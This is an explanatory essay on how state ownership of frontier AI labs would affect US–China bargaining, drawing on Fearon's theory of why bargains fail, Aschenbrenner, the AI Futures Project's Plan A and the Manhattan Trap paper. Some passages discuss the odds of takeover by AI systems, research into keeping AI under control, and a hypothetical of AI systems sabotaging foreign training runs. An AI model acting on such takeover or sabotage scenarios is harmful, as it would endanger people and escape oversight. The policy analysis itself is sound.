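# How state ownership of frontier AI changes the prospects for US–China bargaining

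## What it means for a state to own frontier AI, and why bargains fail

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. Companies run nearly all of those projects. In the United States the leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI; in China they include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Neither government owns any of them, but both have a growing say in how these firms train their systems, who may use them and when the public gets them. During 2026 politicians in Washington began to discuss having the state own a stake of up to half in the companies.

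Most of that discussion has been about money and jobs at home, but ownership would matter abroad too. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and leaders in both countries treat AI as a source of military and economic strength. Suppose the US government owned OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading American developers outright. Would Chinese leaders find it easier to reach an agreement with Washington about dangerous systems, since a single party could sign on behalf of every developer? Or would they see a rival state building a weapon, and feel a more urgent need to stop it?

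The effect of state ownership on US–China bargaining depends partly on what ownership would let a government do that it cannot already do, and partly on why bargains between rival states fail.

### Title and control

A state owns frontier AI, in the strict sense, when it holds legal title to all or a majority of a developer or its systems. A state controls frontier AI when it decides who may train, hold, use or release a system, whoever holds the title. A state can have either without the other, though newspapers tend to use "nationalising AI" for both. The chipmaker Intel sold 9.9% of its stock to the US government in August 2025, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A stake of that size gains value when the share price rises, but it does not let an official decide which chips Intel makes. US Steel is nearer the opposite case.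 CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists a "golden share" in the company among the government's deals. Such a share typically carries vetoes over certain decisions while the ordinary shares stay in private hands.

The decisions that matter for AI are about custody of the systems, access to them and their release. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a comparison of the two countries in The Cairo Review, starts from this point and treats seizing a company as the far end of a continuum that governments enter much earlier.

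Writers use "soft nationalisation" in two senses. Adam Thierer, who opposes every form of it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies the term to equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals. More commonly, and more usefully for this question, it means that a government gains control through reporting rules, contracts and access rights without taking ownership. So one writer who warns about soft nationalisation may mean government shareholding without control, while another means the reverse.

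### The ladder

A government can promise another state only what it can make its own developers do, so we can rank the forms of state involvement by how useful they are in a negotiation.

| Rung | What the government gains | What it can promise a rival | What it can forbid at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Developers must disclose safety tests, large training runs and large stocks of compute (the chips and computing work behind AI) | To pass on warnings, and to give an honest account of how far its developers have got | Concealment, and little else |
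| Early access | Officials test a model before release | To look for agreed dangers, such as help with biological weapons | Nothing where access is voluntary, though officials can ask for a delay |
| Minority equity | A share of the gains, sometimes with votes | Very little | Nothing with non-voting shares; a large voting block can stop some board decisions |
| Control of release and use | Licences or orders settle who may train, hold, sell or publish a system | A ceiling on training, a delay, or a ban on certain uses, for every developer under its law | Any of those acts, if it can detect a breach |
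| National project | The government runs one programme and commands its staff and machines | The pace, the aims and the halting of that programme | Anything inside the programme; outside it, only what the law separately bars |
| Joint project | Several states own or govern one programme | Shared access and a shared say over use | Uses that a partner objects to, if the partners hold vetoes |

Of the forms of state ownership, minority equity has produced most of the headlines, but it adds almost nothing to what Washington could offer Beijing. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends a deliberately passive version, in which a ring-fenced public fund would hold the shares, with votes capped or suspended and no power to direct what models produce. A government could not use such a stake to delay a training run.

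A stake could even make restraint harder. Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concluded that the government would then have a financial reason to help the company grow. Kalash also worries that a state that owns part of a developer will be slower to investigate it or impose liability rules. If Washington had promised Beijing to hold its developers back, it would stand to gain financially from breaking that promise. No one knows how strong this incentive would be. Sixty billion dollars is under 1% of what the federal government spends in a year, so it seems unlikely to outweigh a serious security argument, though it might well tip a close decision.

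If Washington created a national project by taking over one AI developer and left the others alone, it could promise to halt only that developer's work. The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no private competitors racing to build a bomb, so it differs from the national AI project that people often compare with it. To make a promise that covered the whole country, Washington would also need a law that stops private firms from doing the same work. That law would give it control over AI development without requiring it to own any developer.

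### Where the United States stands

The United States tightened reporting requirements for AI developers in 2023 and has since partly loosened them. President Biden's executive order that year used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents special powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Much of the present arrangement depends on developers cooperating voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates models.

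The US government gained early access in June 2026, when a new executive order from Trump rejected any licensing regime but opened a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to submit models for classified testing before release. The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, also describes Executive Order 14409 as ruling out mandatory licences. It is less clear how voluntary the channel is in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation around big launches. Officials have also gone further when alarmed, directing a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. The United States is therefore on the early-access rung, though officials have at times improvised control over releases without settled law for doing so.

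Serious discussion of state equity in AI companies began in the first week of June, with two very different proposals. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, to be paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would have voting rights and as many board seats as the other owners. He introduced the bill on 18 June. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them.

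Trump's scheme is voluntary and much smaller. The news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about firms ceding shares to the government, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken part. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan summarised the report a few days later. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", and said that he and Sanders were not so far apart on economics. Axios reported in *Trump* (2026) that Altman had been pressing the administration on the idea for a year, and that people in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that the president's remarks had surprised some of the leading firms (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

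The two plans would affect a negotiation with China very differently. Trump wants a return on investment, and has pointed to Intel's soaring share price as the model. Sanders said of AI in June that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". Half the shares and half the board fall just short of a majority, so the commission could not order a company to act. But it could stop a company from acting, which is the more useful power for an agreement on restraint.

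Sanders's plan would put a great deal of American AI in public hands without giving the president the power to bargain with it, because a commission would hold the votes attached to the shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. A president who promised Xi Jinping a halt to some line of research could not use the shares to deliver it unless the commissioners agreed.

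Little has come of either plan since. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. Mint, in *‘Maybe I should do it’*, adds that Altman wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. Trump told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalise the laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November he was discussing a stake in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers train on. He said that it was probably not too late to take one, but that he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Mint found no sign of a decision or of earlier negotiations.

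The administration is plainly no longer reluctant to own shares. Mint counted 43 deals for stock or for rights to acquire it, many structured under legal authority that no court has yet tested. None of these reports lists a frontier developer among the companies. Dolan raised the possibility that the government would expand its holdings over time to gain more control. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, has cautioned against stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them once in power.

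Democrats will soon have some of that power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The measures gathering support are mostly about reporting and control. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to broaden reporting of safety incidents and add audits where AI systems help build their successors. A group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department had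 staff and safety rules in place. The bill is still in committee, and Congress would have to win the signature of a Republican president who dislikes AI regulation or override his veto. If it became law, Washington could for the first time make Beijing an offer covering all American frontier AI, without owning a share in any developer.

### Why China steers its developers and has not seized them

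The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could take over its AI companies overnight, as many people in Washington assume, but has little reason to. Chinese developers must already file and register their models with the authorities. Officials can also use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, informal guidance, party channels inside firms, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so formal ownership would add little control. It could also harm the best Chinese laboratories, which depend on young engineers with other options, open exchange with researchers abroad, commercial customers and quick changes of direction. A laboratory that lost its researchers and had to report constantly to ministries could fall behind even with priority access to state-owned chips. Beijing has therefore built what the Cairo Review calls a "strategic exoskeleton" around the firms, with state-owned enterprises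 investing in compute and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan providing for model evaluation and national monitoring. Beijing's calculation might change in circumstances such as a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, resistance to guidance by an indispensable firm, or evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory access before any formal takeover.

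That puts China on the control rung, above the United States, even though it has no national project. This placement rests largely on one analysis of Chinese policy documents, and American officials would dispute parts of it. For instance, the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military, but Lau and colleagues note that the Pentagon lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. If the placement is roughly right, Beijing can already promise more on behalf of its developers than Washington can on behalf of its own. However, several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files of numbers that anyone with enough hardware can run, and neither government can recall those files once people have downloaded them.

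### Three reasons why a good bargain fails

A state can have the power to make a promise and still fail to reach an agreement. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon published *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article that still frames much of the academic work on why states fight. War is expensive and usually ends in a settlement, so Fearon asked why the two sides don't agree on that settlement without fighting first.

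A lawsuit has the same structure. Suppose a builder is suing a customer for $100,000. Both know that the builder has a 60% chance of winning, and each side will spend $10,000 on lawyers if the case goes to court. At trial, the builder can expect to gain $50,000 ($60,000 minus fees) and the customer can expect to lose $70,000 ($60,000 plus fees), so any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial. Fearon argued that a range like this almost always exists between states too, because fighting destroys things that both could have kept. In the AI case, the fighting could be a war, sabotage of data centres, or a race in which both sides skip safety work they would rather have done. If leaders are rational and the range exists, something must keep them from settling inside it, and Fearon identified three possible reasons.

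One reason bargains fail is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The owner of a used car knows whether the gearbox is failing. Buyers can't rely on what the owner tells them, because every owner will say the gearbox is fine. They therefore offer less than a sound car is worth, and the owner of a sound car keeps it. Washington and Beijing each know more about their own unreleased systems than about the other's. Each might exaggerate its progress to win concessions, or play it down to avoid provoking an attack. Each also has a reason to say nothing, because a convincing demonstration might teach the rival how to copy the system.

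Another reason bargains fail is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and a reason to break the deal. Suppose a restaurant owner asks his cook to teach him her recipes and promises to raise her pay next year in return. Both would gain from the deal, but she refuses because he will no longer need her once he knows the recipes. Even if he is sincere today, he may have no reason to keep his promise next year. Fearon applied this reasoning to states whose relative strength is changing. If China expects AI to make the United States far stronger in three years, it can trust an American promise not to exploit that strength only to the extent that something will hold the United States to it then. If nothing will, Chinese leaders may prefer a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Concessions can create the same problem. If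 China agreed to stop training large models while the United States kept its lead in chips, China would be weaker in the next negotiation and might have to concede more.

The remaining obstacle is a stake that the parties cannot divide. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because people can usually take turns or compensate each other. A separating couple with one dog can alternate weeks, or one can keep the dog and the other the car. AI may be a harder case than most. Some writers expect it to give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and to keep doing so, and states could not divide such a lead. If these writers are wrong and the gains come gradually, the stakes look more like trade or territory, which states have often divided.

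A court will enforce a settlement between the builder and his customer, and the cook could ask for a written contract, but no court can make the United States or China keep its word on AI. A bargain that both prefer to conflict can therefore fail, even if both understand it and intend to keep it, because neither can see what will hold the other to it later.

### Four views of what ownership would do

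Those who think state ownership makes agreement easier argue that a government at the top of the ladder in the table above can promise the most. If each state owned its country's frontier AI, the two leaders could settle matters that the two industries cannot. Those who think ownership leads to preventive coercion argue that a rival would see a state that commands the leading AI, and might use it to stop everyone else, as a danger to forestall. Others hold that control matters and ownership does not, because Beijing will look at what Washington can order its developers to do, regardless of who owns the shares. Advocates of joint or multinational ownership think that no purely national arrangement will reassure a rival, and that the two governments would have to own the decisive systems together.

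These camps disagree about facts more than values. They disagree about whether ownership gives a government any power over developers that licences and orders would not. They also disagree about whether ownership makes a government's promises more credible, because an owner who can order a project to stop can also order it to restart, and it is unclear which power a rival would weigh more heavily. Inspection is also disputed, since a state might open its laboratory to inspectors under a treaty or classify everything inside. Much also depends on how large a shift in power Beijing expects from American AI, and how soon. If the expected shift is small, even people who fear coercion would have little to fear from ownership. If it is very large, a promise from Washington may not be enough whoever owns the laboratories, and the case for joint ownership gets stronger, provided the two rivals could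 agree on how to run a joint project.

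## The case that state ownership makes agreement easier

If Washington and Beijing each owned every frontier developer in their country, a deal would depend on two owners instead of half a dozen or more companies, and each owner could order its developers to stop work. State security services would guard the models, so a theft could not change either side's position overnight. The two governments already employ diplomats and arms inspectors who could negotiate and verify a deal. Laboratories with the same owner would also have less reason to race one another for customers.

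The writers this argument draws on mostly have other goals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, favours a government-led project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, but chiefly so that the United States will win. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a national project at length in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and recommend against it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development and asks only how to make a centralised project less dangerous. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a detailed plan for a US–China deal that would leave the developers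 privately owned.

### One chain of command

Aschenbrenner expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. In his account, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. The government need not literally nationalise the laboratories. They might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, so the state would have control but might never own them. He concedes that this arrangement would be unusually private for weapons of mass destruction, since the companies that make parts for American nuclear weapons may never possess an assembled one. He calls his main claim a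 prediction, but he also argues that the project is the only sane option and that it would be better to start early.

He wants the government in command largely because he thinks chief executives should not hold so much power, but his account also contains an argument about restraint. He imagines a moment when safety tests give ambiguous results and leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. The leaders of a single government project would not also have to worry, as a company's leaders would, that other American companies might not wait.

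Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what an order to stop would require in practice. She describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans in every kind of mental work. The project would define levels of risk at which work must stop, let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and require staff to show that the next stage is safe before they begin it. A board with legal authority from Congress could block the training of a new model. She also proposes an emergency line for reporting dangers to leaders, modelled on CRITIC, a system US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

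Her plan also includes a division of the project to track rival states' progress and prepare for talks in a crisis, such as the discovery of an unacceptable risk or a threat of military action. Another team would develop technology to check compliance with a future treaty. The leaders would keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely.

A president in command of the American project could offer to pause on condition that China did the same, and could bring together the people who understood the danger and the people conducting the talks. This is probably the best reason to think that government command would help with a bargain. Several private laboratories have written their own rules for pausing, but a chief executive who pauses gets nothing from Beijing in return.

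But ownership is only one way to get that command. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act may let a president control who gets computing power and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A president could use these powers together to shut down frontier training outside the project without nationalising any company, though it is unclear whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

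In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the AI Futures plan, Friedman doubts that presidents can reorganise the industry as easily as the plan assumes. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, and courts hear property and constitutional claims. If the government already owned the laboratories, most of the property claims would be gone, but to buy or seize them it would first have to get past the same Congress and courts. Ownership would therefore help most if Washington had acquired the companies before talks with Beijing began suddenly, in a crisis too short for a lawsuit.

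### Seven companies or two governments

Take the four leading American developers and the three Chinese ones. Suppose that a deal works only if all seven keep it, that each has a 95% chance of doing so, and that one company's behaviour has no bearing on another's. The chance that all seven comply is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If two governments own the developers instead, and each government is as reliable as one of the companies was, the chance is

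0.95² ≈ 0.90

The risk of a breach falls from 30% to 10%. Barnett and Scher make a similar point without numbers. They say a national project might make it easier to slow or halt American AI later, because fewer developers would have to coordinate, though the passage otherwise warns against such a project.

The calculation assumes that the companies behave independently, but they don't. If OpenAI and xAI suspected Anthropic of cheating, they would be more likely to cheat themselves. An election or a war scare might tempt all of them in the same week. For a given level of reliability, clustered breaches leave more cases in which nobody cheats. If each of the seven companies is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them comply could be anywhere from 65%, if no two ever cheat at the same time, to 95%, if they always keep or break the deal together. The upper figure is better than the one for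 two independent governments.

One law can also bind every company in a country. Suppose that each government passes such a law and has a 95% chance of keeping it in force. If companies always obey a law in force, the chance that the deal holds is 0.90, the same as with two state owners, and it stays at 0.90 whether there are seven companies or seventy. More realistically, some will try to evade the law. If each company has a 1% chance of getting away with a breach, the figure for seven is

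0.95² × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.84

On these numbers, state ownership adds at most six percentage points. The advantage could be smaller, because better enforcement could achieve some of that gain without state ownership, and the managers of a state laboratory might also disobey orders.

The example also treats every breach as equally bad. With seven independent companies, the chance that three or more break the deal at once is only about 0.4%. With two state owners it is almost 10%, because when either government cheats, at least three laboratories cheat with it. If the main danger is that any one laboratory builds something no one can control, the number of separate decision-makers matters most, and having two is better than having seven. If the danger is that one country gets far ahead of the other, a breach by one company may be tolerable, but a breach by a government that owns all its country's developers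 would not be.

### A steadier lead, and what it might buy

A country can't easily bargain with its lead in AI if a rival might erase that lead by stealing its models. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and considers pausing for six months in return for Chinese restraint. If Chinese spies can copy the newest American model, China could catch up during the pause without training a new model of its own, and a president who knows this will be reluctant to offer the pause.

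Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company probably could not withstand a full Chinese espionage effort. He expects the government to vet and monitor researchers, limit their freedom to leave, move them into secure rooms and guard the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that found preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. But Jeremie and Edouard Harris warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that even a national project could bring Chinese implants into its own data centres if it were built from today's supply chain. Factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and moving that production to the United States would take years. Intelligence agencies could also give private companies much of this protection, as they do with defence contractors.

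In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States and its allies first build a secure lead, perhaps of two years, and offer China a deal once it is clear that they will win. China and other states would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits, promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them and stay out of their internal affairs. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

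He would not try for a treaty earlier because he expects it would collapse. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building more. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a secret programme could let one side dominate the other. Each side would be tempted to start one, if only for fear that the other already had.

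In the lawsuit between the builder and his customer, any settlement between $50,000 and $70,000 suited both. A bigger lead is like a better chance of winning for the builder. If his chance rises from 60% to 80%, he will accept no less than $70,000 and the customer will pay up to $90,000. The settlement would be higher, but the range is still $20,000 wide. If his chance stays at 60% but he finds a lawyer who charges $2,000 instead of $10,000, he will accept no less than $58,000. The customer will still pay no more than $70,000, so the range shrinks to $12,000.

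A national project might both improve the United States' odds of winning the race and make the race less costly for it. Better odds would get Washington better terms without making a deal more likely. A less costly race would make a deal harder to reach, because Washington would have less to gain from avoiding the race.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh accepts that a stronger American position could persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but worries that it could also make racing more attractive to Washington. He also thinks a late deal would be harder to verify than an early one, because there would be many more chips to find after years of hostile competition. The two sides would also be negotiating over higher stakes with worse information.

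Another weakness of Aschenbrenner's offer is that Beijing would have to wait until the United States could dictate terms and then trust it not to do so. He himself expects strong incentives for a first strike in the meantime.

### Deals that leave the companies in private hands

Marsh sorts the routes to AGI into four plans. Under Plan A, the United States and China sign a verified agreement to slow down. Under Plan B, there is no strong agreement, but the US government is heavily involved. It builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for automated research into keeping AI systems under control, while sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate, including Chinese ones. Plans C and D leave the companies to race, and the leading company worries about safety only in Plan C. Marsh thinks a takeover by AI systems or a small group of people is roughly half as likely under Plan A as under Plan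 B. Plan B most resembles Aschenbrenner's project, and Marsh treats it as a fallback in case there is no deal.

The AI Futures Project turned Plan A into a year-by-year scenario in July 2026, calling it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others keep training and selling models there. Both governments cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they pause, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

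In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while everyone checked what the others were doing. The plan lets several companies in several countries reach the frontier, because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control the most capable systems. Kokotajlo and his coauthors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening. Still, people who have worked hard on how the two countries might reach a deal chose to keep a competitive industry, and they would see a single state owner as a danger.

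The same is broadly true of the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states and would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers have already exceeded the proposed ceiling, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That ceiling is also a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act now before Congress.

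The coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about four years to reach the ceiling, so a hidden cluster of that size could do little. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access and might later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips.

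The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make compliance harder to verify. Members would enforce the agreement with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if they had to.

None of these main components requires a government to own a developer. States take on the duties and impose them on companies by law. They would also supply the diplomats and inspectors whoever owned the developers, so this part of the case for ownership is weak. Ownership might add some expertise to government. Marsh believes that in 2025 only a handful of people in the federal government understood where AI was heading, and a national project would put hundreds of researchers on the public payroll.

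A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a deal with China is incompatible with private ownership. If leaders believe that superintelligence is coming and is dangerous, they will not leave it to companies, and if they don't believe it, they have no reason to make a deal. This is a persuasive reason to expect frightened governments to want control. But Plan A and the draft treaty would both give them a great deal of control, because officials would decide what anyone could train and where the chips could go. The argument still needs a reason why leaders with those powers would also want ownership.

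State ownership might make agreement easier by removing a source of lobbying against it. Marsh expects AI companies to be extremely powerful by the time the two countries need to verify a deal, and to lobby hard against any plan that unplugs their chips. If the state had bought out the private shareholders, they would no longer have a lobby opposing such a plan. But the Treasury would then lose the revenue from every unplugged chip.

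### Whether ending the race at home slows the race abroad

American developers compete with one another as well as with China. If a single owner merged them, none would have to cut safety tests short to beat another to market. Kokotajlo also believes that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Together, these claims suggest that merging the American developers would slow AI progress in both countries.

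This argument holds only if the merged project moves more slowly than the separate companies did. Aschenbrenner wants his project to pool the West's best scientists and use every chip it can find, so it would not be slower. Barnett and Scher also think that centralisation could speed up the project and extend its lead. If four companies of equal size each put half their computing power into one large training run, a merged project could use the same total for a single run four times as large, and government money could add to that. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which for the United States today would be roughly $150 billion a year.

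A merger would make it easier to slow down. A company with a lead of one year over China and one month over its nearest American rival can delay by only a month before that rival catches up. A merged project with the same lead over China could delay by several months and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner himself writes that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to give up part of their lead for safety. But the project he proposes is meant to win a race with China, so its managers would be under pressure to give up as little of that lead as possible.

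Stronger security would also make a pause by the United States alone less effective. China can build on American work because much of it leaks through publication, released models or theft. A national project that kept its secrets would slow China at first, but Chinese developers would then rely on their own research, and an American pause would do less to hold them back. Even in 2025, with that leakage, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into a unilateral American pause.

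Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his proposals would limit how developers use their computing power, with perhaps 80% reserved for serving customers and 20% for research. This rule would slow the race among American companies without merging them, because no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying it. A government that owned all the companies could impose the same limit, but it would have little reason to if it had bought them to beat China.

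## The case that state ownership leads to preventive coercion

A government that bought its country's AI developers to stay ahead of a rival would eventually have to decide how to use its lead. It could sell the products, build weapons with them, or offer the rival the sort of deal that Aschenbrenner describes. It could also take decisive action, which means using its lead to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. For example, it might break into foreign data centres and ruin the training runs there.

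State ownership could make the country ahead in AI more tempted to take decisive action, and make other countries more afraid that it will. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to disable their AI projects, they might attack the American ones first. Coercion could therefore come from the lagging country as well as the leading one.

### A crime or an act of state

If an American company, on its own initiative, used an AI system to get into DeepSeek's data centres and wreck a training run, its executives would have committed a crime under American law. The president could telephone Xi Jinping, say that the government had neither ordered the attack nor known of it, have the executives arrested and offer compensation. Xi might not believe all of this, but if he wanted to avoid a confrontation, it would give him a way to do so. International law would help, since a state is generally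 responsible for a company's conduct only when the state instructed or controlled that conduct.

If the system belonged to the US government and an official gave the order, the president could no longer blame anyone else. One nuclear-armed state would be coercing another, and Chinese leaders would have to consider what else the system could reach, including the computers that control their missiles. Washington would also find it harder to back down after acting in its own name.

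Whether the president gave the order matters more here than who owns the laboratory. A president who asked a private company to act would be just as responsible. Chinese leaders might doubt a US denial even if the company were private, because US officials test companies' models before release and expect to hear about every big launch. But if the government owned the laboratory, hardly anyone in Beijing would believe a denial, even if the laboratory's managers had acted alone.

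A government might still be less likely than a company to take decisive action, because it employs people whose job is to think about nuclear escalation. A chief executive who believed a competitor was a week away from building something uncontrollable would probably have no such advisers. But a company has no army, and fear of Chinese missile strikes on its data centres ought to discourage it from acting. State ownership could make decisive action rarer but more dangerous when it happens, and nobody has evidence on how the two effects compare.

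### The Manhattan trap

China could respond before any decisive action. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that would justify an American race to superintelligence also give China a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They accept these beliefs only for the sake of argument, to work out what else would follow from them.

This case depends on two beliefs. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still destroy Los Angeles could still refuse American demands. The second belief is that governments act rationally, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.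 If the Chinese government did not understand this, it would not be racing the United States to build it.

If both beliefs are true, Chinese leaders would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent on the day the American project succeeded, so they would have to act before then. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might hope to keep a smaller attack from escalating. They could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, or in the extreme case tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full American retaliation.

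The paper considers three ways the United States might avoid preventive coercion by China. First, Beijing might not have recognized what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. Second, Washington might hide its progress, but Chinese intelligence could monitor the project's energy use, construction, suppliers and researchers. Third, Beijing might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself. This requires the two countries to be nearly level, so the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it extra months for safety work.

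Better security, one of the main attractions of a national project, makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can no longer steal the project's research, force may be the only way left for China to stop the United States from pulling ahead. Protecting the research also tends to concentrate people and machines in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

This argument does not depend directly on who owns the project. Katzke and Futerman's example of American talk that would alarm Beijing is a call for "robust military superiority" by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a private company. State ownership matters because a government is more likely to merge the laboratories and fortify them, and because Chinese leaders would have less doubt about who would use the resulting AI.

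The limited evidence on how people would behave comes from exercises. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players don't face the consequences of a war, so they are probably bolder than real leaders would be. Still, the exercises suggest that belief in a decisive advantage could push governments towards force even if the belief is wrong.

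Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

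10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

Each government would need only about 11% confidence that the other would hold back from racing to do the same. But this result depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone, which reflects their expectation that the winner would face war, loss of control over the AI it built and the ruin of its democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, each government would need 50% confidence, and if it were worth more than 10, both would race whatever they expected the other to do. A government with a well-guarded project close to completion would probably value racing alone more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

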